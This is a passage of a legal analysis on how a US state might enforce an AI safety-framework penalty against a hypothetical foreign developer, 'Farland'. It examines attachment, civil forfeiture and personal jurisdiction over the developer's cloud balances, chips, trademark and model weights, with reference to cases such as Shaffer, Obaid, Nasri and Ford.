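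The state in Farland's case would start with a weaker argument than Timoria on location but a stronger one on fairness. Farland's home is abroad, so the owner's-home rule places its intangible property there, and the state would need a second rule to place the same property within its own borders too. On fairness, Farland chose its cloud provider, while the agents had no say in where Duelbits sent its claims.

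### What does a prepaid cloud balance consist of?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets selected customers send it dollars in advance, which it draws on automatically as invoices fall due (*Using Advance Pay*, 2026). It also sells reserved capacity for an upfront fee, for a term of one or three years (*prepay services*). If Farland spent $4 million on Advance Pay, it has a sum of money on account, but if it reserved capacity, it has a right to use machines.

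Virginia's highest court decided a case about domain names on a similar difference. Umbro International had won a $23,489.98 judgment against a Canadian company that had registered umbro.com. To collect it, Umbro tried to garnish 38 of the company's domain names, which meant seizing them from the registrar, and have the sheriff auction them. Justice Kinser (2000) ruled against Umbro in *Network Solutions, Inc. v. Umbro International, Inc.* She reasoned that a domain name does not work without the registrar's continuing service, and that a contract for services was not a "liability" that creditors could garnish under Virginia's statute. Otherwise, a creditor could garnish a debtor's prepaid satellite television subscription. Creditors could still garnish money due under a contract.

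Two justices dissented. In their view, the Canadian company held a valuable asset that the registrar owed it, because it had paid its fees and received the exclusive use of the names. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to treat names as property. Judge William Fletcher (2010) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Office Depot, Inc. v. Zuccarini*. A creditor had gone after a debtor's domain names in the part of California where VeriSign, the registry for every .com and .net address, had its headquarters, and the court held that the names were located there. But a federal court in Virginia extended *Umbro* to a bankruptcy. *Federal Court in Virginia Court Says Domain Names Are Not Property* reports that the judge refused to count a web address and a telephone number as property of the bankrupt estate.

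In a state that follows *Umbro*, Farland's reserved capacity looks much like the television subscription, so the state probably could not garnish it. A dollar balance is harder to classify. Kinser started from the principle that a creditor acquires no greater right than the debtor had. If Farland can demand its unused $4 million back, the provider owes it money, as a bank owes its depositors, and the state can collect that debt. If Farland can only spend the money on compute, the state would be seizing a right to compute, which it may have no use for and may be unable to sell. The standard AWS customer agreement, for example, forbids customers to transfer their rights without AWS's consent. The state's lawyers should therefore read the provider's refund terms before drafting their filings.

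They should also check which company owes the money. Under the same agreement, as it stood in June 2026, a customer in Singapore contracts with a Singapore company, and a customer in most of Europe, the Middle East or Africa contracts with one in Luxembourg. Customers in unlisted countries contract with Amazon Web Services, Inc., in Seattle. A customer that changes the country on its account can change its contracting party without signing anything new. In the worked example, the provider is based in the state, so a rule that locates a debt where the debtor is based puts the $4 million there. A real developer's balance with a well-known American brand might instead be owed by a company in Luxembourg.

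The agreement also sends disputes with the Seattle company to arbitration or, failing that, to courts in King County, Washington. This gives a foreign customer some warning that it may have to litigate in the United States, which the agents in *Timoria* never had. But the customer accepts those terms for disputes about AWS's services, and the agreement generally gives no rights to outsiders, such as a state seeking a penalty.

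Many cloud accounts would contain little property for a state to claim, because AWS ordinarily bills customers monthly for what they have already used. A customer on those terms owes AWS money and is owed only service. The account may still hold credit memos or unapplied cash, which AWS (2025) lists, alongside prepaid money, as funds that a customer can apply to its invoices. Apart from those, a state that took over a pay-as-you-go account would gain little more than the chance to buy compute at the usual price.

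Farland's prepaid balance would also run out in four months if it used $1 million of compute a month, well before most lawsuits end. The state would therefore have to freeze the money at the start of the case, and the provider would presumably insist on first taking what Farland already owed it.

### Owned chips and rented ones

The 500 chips in the data-centre hall raise none of these difficulties. They are tangible goods that belong to Farland, and they are in the state until someone moves them. If the state had a valid judgment against Farland, state officers could seize the chips and sell them.

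A state could not seize and sell chips that Farland only rents to collect a penalty from it, because the cloud provider owns them. If two developers trained models on identical chips in the same building, a sheriff could take chips only from the developer that had bought them. A developer that rents may also have its account with a provider in one state while its models run on servers in another. AWS, for example, lets customers choose the region where it stores their data.

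Even for physical goods, location can be weak evidence about the owner. In a footnote in *Shaffer*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that the presence of property in a state does not always show that its owner expected the state's protection, and cited an article about goods that reach a state in unusual ways. If the landlord of the hall moved Farland's racks across the state line without telling anyone, the chips would be in the second state, but Farland would have done nothing to put them there. In the worked example, however, Farland chose the hall. Whether using compute in a state is itself a contact with that state is a separate question from whether the chips are there to seize.

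### The app-store money and the trademark

The $6 million that the app store owes Farland is an ordinary debt. Under *Harris v. Balk*, it would have been located wherever the store could be sued, including the state, where the store is based. In *Rush v. Savchuk* (1980), Marshall gave that location no weight as a basis for jurisdiction over the person owed the debt, because "intangible property has no actual situs."

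As with the cloud balance, whether there is anything to collect can depend on who owes the money. In *Peterson v. Islamic Republic of Iran*, Judge Betty Fletcher (2010) considered a claim by people who held a default judgment of more than $2.6 billion against Iran. They asked an American court to give them whatever CMA CGM, a French shipping company, owed Iran for using its harbours. *Where Plaintiffs obtained $2.6 billion default judgment* (2018) reports that the appeals court ruled that these payments were not "property in the United States." The ruling depended on the immunity that protects a foreign government's property, so it does not govern a private company like Farland. But it suggests that if Farland's contract were with an overseas subsidiary of the app store, the debt might be outside the country even though the user, the phone and the purchase were all in the state.

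The trademark is the least promising asset. A federal registration covers the whole country and belongs to no particular state. The owner's-home rule would put it abroad. The reasoning in *Office Depot* might put it in Virginia, where the federal trademark office is, but then it would not be located in any other state. The court in *Office Depot* adopted the creditor's theory over a similar objection. According to Finnegan's *March 2010 Issue* (2010), a law firm's newsletter, the debtor argued that the theory would place every .com and .net name in the district where VeriSign had its headquarters.

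Even once located, the trademark would not be easy to sell. In *Umbro*, Kinser noted that the law had historically kept sheriffs from seizing several kinds of intellectual property, and she cited a 1949 Virginia decision that there is "no property in a trade-mark" apart from its use in a business. Someone who bought Farland's name without its models would have a brand with no product.

### A copy of the model

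Farland's most valuable possession is probably its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Suppose it keeps one copy on a server it rents in the state. The provider owns the server, but under a standard agreement such as AWS's, Farland still owns the weights.

A dictionary definition that Laster quoted in *Timoria* lists "computer programs" and "services paid for in advance" as intangible assets. If weights are like programs, the owner's-home rule puts them in Farland's country. The state would answer that this copy is on a particular disk in a building its officers can visit. That answer seems right, though incomplete, and it makes the copy easier to locate than ether, which exists on thousands of computers at once.

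But a company that has other copies of the weights can keep using them after the state seizes one. To raise money, the state would need to sell someone the right to use the weights, which is separate from ownership of the disk. If copyright protects the weights, an 1852 decision, which Kinser cited, held that a creditor cannot seize and sell a copyright by ordinary execution, though it may be able to reach one through a separate court proceeding. An encrypted copy would be worth even less to a buyer without the key. Farland could also delete the copy from abroad as soon as it heard about the lawsuit. The weights may matter to a regulator who wants to stop a model from running, but seizing them is a poor way to collect $10 million.

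### Why the penalty claim still fails

Even if a court agrees that the balance, the chips, the $6 million, the trademark and the weights are all within the state's borders, the state still has to connect them to its claim. Farland's failure to publish a safety framework did not depend on any of them.

These assets would support jurisdiction much better if the claim were about them, as in a dispute between Farland and the provider over who was entitled to the unused $4 million. A rival might also allege that Farland had copied the weights from a server in the state, which would resemble Laster's example of a thief who reaches into Delaware. In either suit the court would need to know what happened to the asset, whereas in the penalty case it would only need to know how much the asset would sell for. Jurisdiction in the penalty case would therefore be what Laster calls "property-unrelated jurisdiction,"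 the kind that *Shaffer* rejected.

The state's lawyers might reply that Farland trained its model on the chips in the data-centre hall, and that the missing document should have described that model. This argument is better than one based on the chips' resale value, but it concerns what Farland did in the state. If it succeeds, the state can sue Farland directly without first seizing anything. If it fails, a broader rule about where assets are located will not help. A Delaware statute placed the Greyhound shares in Delaware, and Laster found that the ether was there too, but neither plaintiff was allowed to proceed.

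## When can a court proceed against the asset itself?

So far the state has wanted Farland's assets only for their cash value. In a civil forfeiture, by contrast, the government claims a particular asset because someone used it to break the law or bought it with the profits of a crime. The asset becomes the defendant, which is why forfeiture cases have names like *United States v. $1,106,775 in U.S. Currency*. The suit is about the property, and Marshall expected the place where the property is located to have jurisdiction over most such suits.

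American legislatures have authorised forfeiture for more than 200 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015). Modern law allows both criminal and civil forfeiture. Criminal forfeiture is part of prosecuting a defendant, so it is of little use against a company the court cannot reach. Civil forfeiture is a suit against the property itself (in rem) and does not require a conviction.

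### From seizure to sale

A state could forbid anyone to train an advanced AI model there without publishing a safety framework, and make chips used in a violation forfeitable. The statute would have to authorize forfeiture expressly, since a court cannot take property merely because its owner broke a law. In *United States v. Ursery* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court described a "sharp distinction" between forfeitures of things and civil penalties against wrongdoers, and Farland's state provides only for a penalty.

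If the state followed federal practice, its officers would next take control of the property. They could remove Farland's racks from the data-centre hall or have the landlord lock the door. Intangible property is harder to take control of. In a complaint against some cryptocurrency, the Justice Department (2026) acknowledged that the property "is not tangible" but said the government already possessed it, having seized it from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Because the government had custody, it did not need an argument like Timoria's about where a cryptocurrency is located.

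The government must then notify everyone it knows to have an interest in the property. For the chips, that would mean Farland, the landlord, and any bank that had lent money against them. The government also publishes a general notice, because the judgment will bind even people it does not know about.

Owners have to file a claim to the property, and one who claims to be innocent can permanently lose their rights by failing to meet technical filing requirements. Law360's *2nd Circ. Ruling Shows Procedural Perils Of Civil Forfeiture* (2026) cites *U.S. v. Ross*, decided in December 2025, as an example. The government may also send claimants written questions about who they are and how they are connected to the property, so Farland should expect to explain how it came to own the chips. In a dispute involving such questions, a trial judge threw out Oak Porcelli's claim to money from a vehicle.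 The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the claim, as Devin's Digest's *En banc civil forfeiture decision* (2026) reports.

If someone files a valid claim, the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000, which governs most federal civil forfeitures, requires the government to show that the property is more likely than not forfeitable. If the government's theory is that someone used the property to commit a crime, it must also show a "substantial connection" between the two. An owner who did not know about the crime can keep the property. If the government wins, it owns the property and can sell it. In October 2026, a federal judge ended one long-running case by awarding the government a brokerage account containing about $6.9 million, which it had linked to bribery at the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, according to MLex's *Judge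 orders forfeiture of brokerage account funds in Odebrecht-linked US case*.

### The Palantir shares

None of these steps establishes that the court has power over the owner, and one owner argued that the court needed that power. Tarek Obaid, a Saudi citizen, ran PetroSaudi, an oil and gas exploration company. The federal government alleged that conspirators had diverted billions of dollars from 1MDB, an investment company owned by the government of Malaysia, and had moved more than $1 billion of it to a Swiss account through 1MDB's joint venture with PetroSaudi. Obaid received $153 million from that account. He wired $2 million from Switzerland to a bank in California to buy 2.5 million preferred shares in Palantir, which then had its principal place of business there. The government sued the shares as proceeds of the fraud. Obaid confirmed that he owned them and asked the court to dismiss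 the case, arguing that he lacked minimum contacts.

Obaid lost by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Obaid* (2020). Judge Johnnie Rawlinson read *Shaffer* as a decision about quasi in rem suits only. In *Shaffer*, Delaware had taken the Greyhound shares only to make their owners appear in court. The government wanted to keep Obaid's shares, and its whole case concerned where the money for them came from. Rawlinson also pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had never expressly overruled its older cases basing in rem jurisdiction on the presence of the property, and she thought it would be "exceeding strange" for the Court to abolish such an old distinction without saying so.

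Rawlinson also relied on a more recent case, *Tennessee Student Assistance Corp. v. Hood* (2004). A borrower had asked a bankruptcy court to cancel student loans guaranteed by a Tennessee agency, and the agency claimed the immunity from suit that the Constitution gives states. The U.S. Supreme Court let the borrower proceed because the bankruptcy court had power over her property and debts and did not need power over Tennessee. Rawlinson concluded that the court in Obaid's case likewise needed power only over the shares.

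Judge Sandra Ikuta dissented and would have sent the case back for a minimum-contacts analysis. By her count, two other federal appeals courts had applied *Shaffer* to ordinary in rem suits and seven had expressly read it to cover them. Her reading of Marshall's opinion is better, because he refers to jurisdiction in rem as well as quasi in rem. *Hood* is also an awkward precedent for the majority, because it concerned a state's immunity rather than the fairness of a suit to a private owner abroad.

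The disagreement might not have changed the result. Obaid had sent money to California to buy shares in a California company, and the suit was about those shares. A court that applied the minimum contacts test could well have found sufficient contacts.

Farland's position is similar. State courts do not have to follow *Obaid*, but a state's lawyers cannot safely assume that theirs will. However, Farland chose to put its chips in the state, and a suit alleging that it used those chips there to break the law would have a fair chance even under Ikuta's approach because, unlike the penalty case, it would concern Farland's own conduct in the state.

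### Must the court control the property?

*Obaid* did not require contacts between the court and the owner. The issue in Younes Nasri's case was whether a court must have some control over the property.

Nasri, a Canadian living in Dubai, has apparently never entered the United States. American prosecutors accused him of leading Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold criminals encrypted BlackBerry phones that could be erased remotely. The company's chief executive had already agreed to hand over $80 million and implicated Nasri. The government filed suit against about $1.2 million held in two accounts at a bank in Liechtenstein. Nasri claimed the money but would not come to the United States to face the criminal charges, so a trial judge struck his claim under a law that lets courts reject claims by fugitives.

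The government relied on a 1992 amendment to the federal forfeiture statute. When forfeitable property is in another country, the amendment lets the government sue in any American district where some of the underlying wrongdoing took place. The Ninth Circuit had read the amendment to mean that a court need not control the property. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Third, Fourth and D.C. Circuits had read it the same way.

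In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Nasri* (2024), Judge Roopali Desai wrote for two of the three judges that courts in those earlier cases had interpreted the statute without considering whether the Constitution allowed the result. She held that due process requires actual or constructive control of the property. Constructive control means, roughly, that someone else is holding the property for the court. She relied mainly on history, noting that the U.S. Supreme Court had treated seizure as essential to an in rem case since at least 1870 and had repeatedly called judgments void when a court lacked power over the property. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the United States had enough control.

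Judge Jay Bybee joined Desai's opinion but would have gone further. He thought the case was premature because the United States did not hold the money, and that any judgment would therefore be an advisory opinion, which federal courts may not give. Desai answered in a separate concurrence that constructive control was enough to make a judgment effective. She agreed, though, that such suits would be better treated as quasi in rem. That change would limit the judgment to named people's interests, but it would also make the minimum contacts requirement harder to avoid, since even *Obaid* applies *Shaffer* to quasi in rem suits.

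Judge Mark Bennett dissented. He thought Nasri had waived the argument and that the majority had contradicted the statute and the court's own precedents. He warned that the ruling would interfere with foreign relations and the fight against crime. On the majority's concern about notice, he pointed out that Nasri knew about the case and had a chance to be heard. That is a good answer for Nasri, but a forfeiture also cuts off the interest of a creditor or co-owner who has heard nothing. Seizure has long served to warn such people, on the assumption, made in *Pennoyer*, that an owner would notice when property was taken.

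The Ninth Circuit's order in *United States of America v. Younes Nasri* (2025) withdrew the 2024 opinion on September 9, 2025, and barred its use as precedent. The panel issued the replacement now in force on September 2, 2026, and reached the same main conclusion by another split vote. Law360's *Split 9th Circ. Curbs Foreign Asset Forfeiture Without Control* reports that the new opinion requires at least constructive control of the asset, based on the Fifth Amendment. *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases*, an article by a criminal defence firm, says a court must settle the question of control before it can reject a fugitive's claim.

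The defence firm says the new opinion takes its test for constructive control from a 1995 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. In that case, *U.S. v. All Funds on Deposit in any Accounts*, the British authorities had frozen suspected drug money in London and a British court had upheld the freeze. The Second Circuit accepted this as constructive control. According to the firm, the test requires the foreign government to act essentially as an agent of the United States. A treaty promising general help is not enough if that government remains free to release the money to someone else.

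The requirement would not stop the state from seizing Farland's 500 chips, because its officers can enter the hall that holds them. But it suggests that the state could not forfeit another 500 chips in Farland's home country, even if Farland had used both sets to train the same model. The state would need that country's help and would probably have to request it through the federal government, which makes the treaties.

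Control may not be enough either. Reed Smith's *High seas vessel forfeitures face constitutional headwinds* describes a federal suit against a ship in which the government did not allege that the ship or its contents had any physical or legal link to the United States. The owner, Windward Shipmanagement Corp., moved to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. A state that lured Farland's chips across its border to seize them would face a similar objection, but Farland's chips were in the state before any dispute began.

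### Suing a web address

Congress has used the same approach for a kind of property that has no obvious location. The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 lets trademark owners sue people who register domain names that trade on their marks. Many of those people live abroad or give false names. A trademark owner who cannot find the registrant or get personal jurisdiction may instead sue the domain name itself, in the federal district where the company that registered it or the company that keeps the master list of names is located. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it cannot award damages in such a suit.

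Harrods, the London department store, sued 60 domain names under the law. A former affiliate, Harrods Buenos Aires, had registered them through a company in Virginia. The Argentine company argued that the suit violated due process. In *Harrods Ltd. v. Sixty Internet Domain Names* (2002), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, disagreed because the dispute was about who should have the names, and the names were in Virginia. The court upheld the transfer of 54 of them to the London store and sent the claims to the other six back for further proceedings.

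Umbro also wanted domain names registered through a Virginia company, but only so that a sheriff could auction them to pay a judgment. Harrods wanted the names because it claimed that registering them was itself the wrong it was suing over. An AI law could copy that connection between the asset and the claim. It could also copy the order of remedies, since Congress treated a suit against the name as a substitute for a better remedy, available only when the court cannot reach the registrant.

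### Smuggled chips

Federal officers already seize AI chips, but under export law rather than AI safety law. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Alan Hao Hsu, of Texas, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers in a related scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan." The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

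The government has custody of goods once it seizes them, but it owns them only after a forfeiture. These chips are especially easy to forfeit because exporting them was itself the crime, so their link to the offence is clear. It also helped that Hsu was in Texas, where prosecutors could charge him. With a company like Farland, which has no one in the country, the government would have to proceed against the chips alone.

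The gap between the two sums shows how much depends on timing. Officers could take what they could still reach, but they probably could not recover a chip once it had arrived in China. Farland's chips could leave the state just as easily if the company learned of a seizure in advance.

### What would connect a chip to an AI offence?

An AI rule has no equivalent of smuggled goods, so a legislature would have to create the connection between the offence and the property. Farland's present offence, failing to publish a document, involves no chips. If the legislature declared all of a violator's property in the state forfeit, a court would probably treat the forfeiture as a disguised penalty. The chips would again serve only as a source of money, which raises the same problem as in *Shaffer*.

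The rule imagined earlier, which forbids training in the state without a published framework, connects the chips to the offence much better. If Farland trained its model on the 500 chips, it used them to commit the offence. A rule against running such models would cover chips used to answer users' questions. The state would still need evidence of how the chips were used, and Farland might be the only one to have it. If the chips ran only Farland's payroll software, the forfeiture should fail.

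The case for proceeding against Farland's other assets is weaker. The state might reach part of the $6 million from the app store as the proceeds of an unlawful service, but only if the law defined the service as unlawful and the state could trace the money to it. Farland has not yet spent its $4 million cloud balance on compute, so the state would have to show that Farland meant to spend it on a violation. The trademark has no part in the training.

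Rented chips would probably escape forfeiture too. The cloud provider that owned them might know nothing about the missing framework, and an innocent-owner rule like the federal one would then let it keep them. Developers could avoid most of the risk by renting chips or by putting their own in another state.

### How much can the state take?

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and the U.S. Supreme Court treats a forfeiture as a fine if it is at least partly a punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller failed to report that he was taking $357,144 out of the country. The money was lawfully his, and the Court held that forfeiting all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence.

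The limit also applies to the states. After Tyson Timbs pleaded guilty to selling a small amount of heroin, Indiana tried to take his Land Rover, which he had bought for about $42,000 with money from his father's life insurance. The maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the excessive-fines clause applied to Indiana, and the state's highest court later let him keep the car.

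If Farland's chips were worth $30,000 each, all 500 would be worth $15 million, or 1.5 times the $10 million penalty. That ratio is much lower than the one in Timbs's case. But a court would also consider the seriousness of the offence, and Farland would argue that it had only failed to post a document. The state would have a stronger case if Farland had trained a dangerous model and hidden its test results. A legislature could lower the risk that a court would find the forfeiture excessive by capping it at the maximum penalty.

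### A court that can only dispose of chips

If the forfeiture succeeded, the court could transfer the 500 chips to the state, which could sell them. It could not order Farland to write or publish a safety framework, change its model or stop offering the model from machines elsewhere, because its power would extend only to the chips.

The threat of losing the chips might still persuade Farland to comply. A statute could return them as soon as Farland published its framework, which would serve the law's purpose better than an auction. But this would make the procedure more closely resemble Delaware's, which released the Greyhound shares once their owners submitted to the court. The state could answer that Farland, unlike the Greyhound directors, had used the property in the violation. The statute should also let Farland contest the forfeiture without accepting liability for the $10 million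 penalty, to avoid Stevens's objection to the Delaware procedure.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state laws on advanced AI, do not authorize forfeiture. Both rely on civil penalties, which the state's attorney general has to recover by suing the developer.

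## When do compute, sales or filings count as contacts in their own right?

To recover its civil penalty, the state needs personal jurisdiction over Farland, and seizing property will not establish that. But the property is in the state because Farland put chips in a rented hall, paid a local cloud provider and sold subscriptions through a local app store, and a court may treat each of those acts as a contact. If Farland chose to act in the state, and the penalty is closely enough connected with what it did there, the court can hear the claim without a seizure.

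### How close must the connection be?

A claim must "arise out of or relate to" the defendant's contacts with the state. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the two halves of that phrase in *Ford*, which concerned two car crashes. Markkaya Gullett died near her home in Montana after the tread came off a tyre on her Ford Explorer. Adam Bandemer suffered brain damage in Minnesota when the air bag in a friend's Crown Victoria failed to open. Ford had advertised, sold and serviced both models in both states for years. But it had first sold the two cars that crashed in Washington and North Dakota, and later owners had brought them to Montana and Minnesota. Ford argued that only a state where it had designed, built or sold the specific car could hear a claim about it.

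All eight justices who took part ruled against Ford. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them that "arise out of" requires that the contacts caused the claim, while "relate to" covers some links that are not causal. If a company serves the market for a product in a state and the product injures a resident there, the state's courts can hear the case even if the company first sold that item elsewhere.

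Kagan added that "relate to" has "real limits," and used *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court* (2017) to show one. In that case, people from other states had sued in California over the prescription drug Plavix. The manufacturer sold Plavix in California, but these plaintiffs had not bought it, taken it or been harmed by it there, so the California court had no jurisdiction over their claims. Selling a product in a state therefore does not give that state's courts jurisdiction over every claim about the product.

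A state that regulates AI could use two other parts of the opinion. Kagan counted a state's interest in enforcing its own safety regulations as a reason to allow jurisdiction. And even on Ford's narrow theory, a company could be sued where it built the product, and building a car is the closest equivalent to training a model. But Kagan did not decide how jurisdiction works for internet sales. A footnote describes a retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them online, and declines to say whether he could be sued in any state where a decoy causes harm.

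### The MINIMAX application

A federal court in California has since applied the test to a Chinese AI company. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued over Hailuo AI, a service that makes images and short videos from text prompts, alleging that it copied characters such as Darth Vader and Spider-Man. The defendants were Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT), which does business as MiniMax, and Nanonoble, an affiliate in Singapore.

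Delivering court papers to companies abroad can take a long time, but it caused little trouble in Disney's case against Minimax. *Disney v. Minimax case marches on as Disney served Quinn Emanuel attorneys* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the two sides asked the court to accept delivery to the defendants' American lawyers instead of formal service under the Hague Convention, a treaty on serving papers abroad. The agreement left the defendants free to contest the case, and they did.

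AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) sets out the defendants' objections. The defence said MiniMax was only a brand name, so there was no company of that name for the court to bind. SXJT said it had directed nothing at the United States and that any American contacts belonged to Nanonoble. Nanonoble argued that the training had taken place in China, but that argument concerned the reach of American copyright law, not the court's power over the defendants.

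Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, he held that the application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark made a prima facie case for jurisdiction, meaning one good enough to proceed if the court resolves factual disputes in the plaintiff's favour. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes him as writing that the record contained "competing evidence." SXJT could still win on jurisdiction if the evidence later favours it.

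Farland has a US trademark registration, which goes further than an application, but its state would still have to change the argument before using it. The studios sued under federal copyright law, and the court counted the defendants' contacts with the United States as a whole. Rule 4(k)(2) allows this when a federal claim concerns a foreign defendant whom no single state's courts could reach. Farland's penalty arises under state law, so the state must show contacts with its own territory. A trademark application shows interest in the American market, but not in Montana specifically.

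### What a trademark filing proves

The MiniMax ruling also raises the question of how the trademark filing relates to the studios' claim, which concerned copied characters, not the name MINIMAX. The Eleventh Circuit's *Jekyll Island-State Park Authority v. Polygroup Macau Limited* (2025), decided the year before, suggests how a trademark filing can still matter.

Jekyll Island, a body created by the state of Georgia, has run a water park called Summer Waves since 1988. Polygroup Macau, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, registered nearly the same name for swimming pools. It had no American bank account and sold nothing itself. But it had registered more than 60 US trademarks, and its sister companies used the Summer Waves name on hundreds of products sold by American retailers such as Walmart and Costco. Polygroup Macau had also been the sole plaintiff in at least four American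 lawsuits to protect its intellectual property.

Judge Charles Wilson held that a federal court in Georgia could hear the case. He treated trademark registration as "compelling evidence" that a company has sought the benefits of American law, but did not decide whether registration alone would be enough. Jekyll Island's request to cancel the trademarks was clearly linked to the registrations, because it alleged that Polygroup had made false statements in its applications. Its infringement claim was linked less directly, but Wilson found the link sufficient because Polygroup could register the names only by showing that someone was using them in American commerce.

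An applicant for a US trademark must say that it is using the name in American trade or intends to do so soon. On that reasoning, the MINIMAX application was evidence that SXJT meant to do business in the United States under that name, which would counter its claim that only Nanonoble had American contacts. This evidence of SXJT's plans is a more convincing link to a copyright case than the mere fact that it applied for a trademark.

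Other courts have given such filings less weight. LexBlog's *Can trademark applications and administrative proceedings subject a foreign applicant to service* (2023) describes *Haemoscope Corp. v. Pentapharm AG*, a 2002 decision in Illinois. The defendant owned US trademark registrations, but the suit concerned its use of the plaintiff's marks on its website, and the court found no specific jurisdiction. The same year, in *Quick Technologies v. Sage Group*, the Fifth Circuit found no jurisdiction under Rule 4(k)(2), although the foreign defendant had applied for a US trademark and had several other American contacts. Both decisions came before *Ford* loosened the required connection between a defendant's contacts and the claim, so a court might now decide *Haemoscope* differently.

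A trademark owner may also build its brand in a particular state. IP Update's *Pre-Enforcement Commercialization Isn't "Impossible" Basis for Personal Jurisdiction of Nonresident Defendant* reports on a dispute in which Impossible Foods sought a ruling that it did not infringe Impossible X's trademark. The Ninth Circuit held that the claim arose from or related to Impossible X's brand-building in California. If Farland had launched its product at an event in the state, the launch would be a better contact than the registration, provided the penalty concerned the product.

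### A licence file in San Jose

An asset can also count as a contact when it belongs to the plaintiff. Cadence sells software for designing chips and circuit boards. In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Yunjing Intelligent Innovation (Shenzhen) Co., Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), it accused the Chinese companies that make Narwal robot vacuum cleaners of using pirated copies. The software reports unauthorised use to Cadence and had recorded more than 200,000 instances from at least 80 usernames linked to Narwal email addresses.

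Cadence controls access to its software with a licence file, which it generates for each customer and maintains in San Jose, California. The Narwal companies had downloaded their copies from another company's website, and they said the software could run without an internet connection. They argued that California had no jurisdiction over them because they had never contacted a server in the United States.

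Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín disagreed. Federal law forbids bypassing the measures that protect copyrighted works. In her view, the measure here included the licence-file system in California, so the companies made a contact with the state when they used counterfeit files to avoid it. She relied on *Calder v. Jones* (1984), in which Florida-based journalists could be sued in California over an article about an actress who lived and worked there, because they knew that she would suffer most of the harm there. The Narwal companies likewise knew about Cadence and knew that it was in the United States.

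She also found that the companies had probably consented to jurisdiction. Cadence's licence terms require users to accept the California courts, and the pirated installer had automatically clicked "I agree." They said their employees had no authority to bind them, but Narwal had advertised for engineers skilled in Cadence's software. Like Blumenfeld, Martínez-Olguín required only a prima facie case, so these findings are provisional.

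Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* considers the result correct but "sweeping," because American copyright owners whose protection runs partly on an American server could sue pirates around the world. It notes that the judge did not mention *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that Nevada had no jurisdiction over a police officer who had seized money in Georgia from two travellers who lived in Nevada. The blog distinguishes the cases because Cadence was injured in California. That distinction is doubtful, since the travellers also said they had suffered their loss at home. The stronger difference is that the officer had done nothing involving Nevada, whereas the Narwal companies had allegedly defeated a system that Cadence ran in California.

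*Cadence* is more useful to a state than the MiniMax ruling because the judge in *Cadence* looked only for contacts with California. But Cadence was suing over the avoidance of the licence system itself, while Farland's cloud account played no such part in its failure to publish a framework. A closer parallel would be a local publisher suing Farland for breaking through its paywall to collect training data.

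### Who chose the server?

Courts disagree about how much weight to give a server's location. When the online retailer Alibaba sued the makers of a cryptocurrency called Alibabacoin in New York, it pointed out that their websites were hosted there. Baker McKenzie's *U.S. court denies injunction request against Alibaba cryptocurrency creator* (2018) reports that the court found this insufficient under the state's long-arm statute because Alibaba had not also shown that the defendants had probably used the sites to do business with New York customers. The court let Alibaba try again, and Orrick's *The World in U.S. Courts* (2019) reports that a later ruling found jurisdiction.

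In 2020, a federal judge in California gave servers more weight in WhatsApp's suit against NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had sent malicious code to users' phones through WhatsApp's servers, including some in California. The judge thought NSO had sought out those servers as a means of attack, so their location was not an accident.

The decisions are easier to reconcile if the defendant's choice matters more than the machine's location. *Ford* requires contacts that are the defendant's "own choice and not 'random, isolated, or fortuitous.'" Farland chose the hall for its 500 chips and signed a contract to keep them there, so it would struggle to argue that their location was random. This would be true even if Farland chose the hall for its cheap electricity and had no interest in the state's customers.

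Rented compute is less straightforward. If Farland selected a region in the state from its provider's menu, it chose the state. If it ordered capacity anywhere in North America and the provider ran the job there, the provider chose the state, and under *Rush v. Savchuk* the provider's contacts do not automatically become Farland's. But if monthly bills named the data centre and Farland kept using it, the state could argue that Farland had accepted the location. A single night's work moved there during a power cut would prove very little.

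Even if Farland chose the location, the state must still connect the penalty with what Farland did there.

### Selling to residents over the internet

Many foreign developers have no chips in the United States, so their sales will often matter more than their servers. In *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit made it considerably easier to treat online business as a contact with a state. Briskin had used his phone in California to buy something from an online shop. Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the order, allegedly placed tracking software on the phone and used it to gather and sell his data. He sued under California law.

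Shopify said it treated customers in every state alike and was "agnostic as to the location" of the people whose data it collected, according to Duane Morris' *En banc Ninth Circuit decision could significantly increase possible forums*. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had supported that defence by requiring a company to focus on the state in particular. The en banc court overruled them because it thought this requirement would let a company that directs its business at all fifty states escape specific jurisdiction in each of them. Shopify had also conceded that it could tell Briskin's phone was in California.

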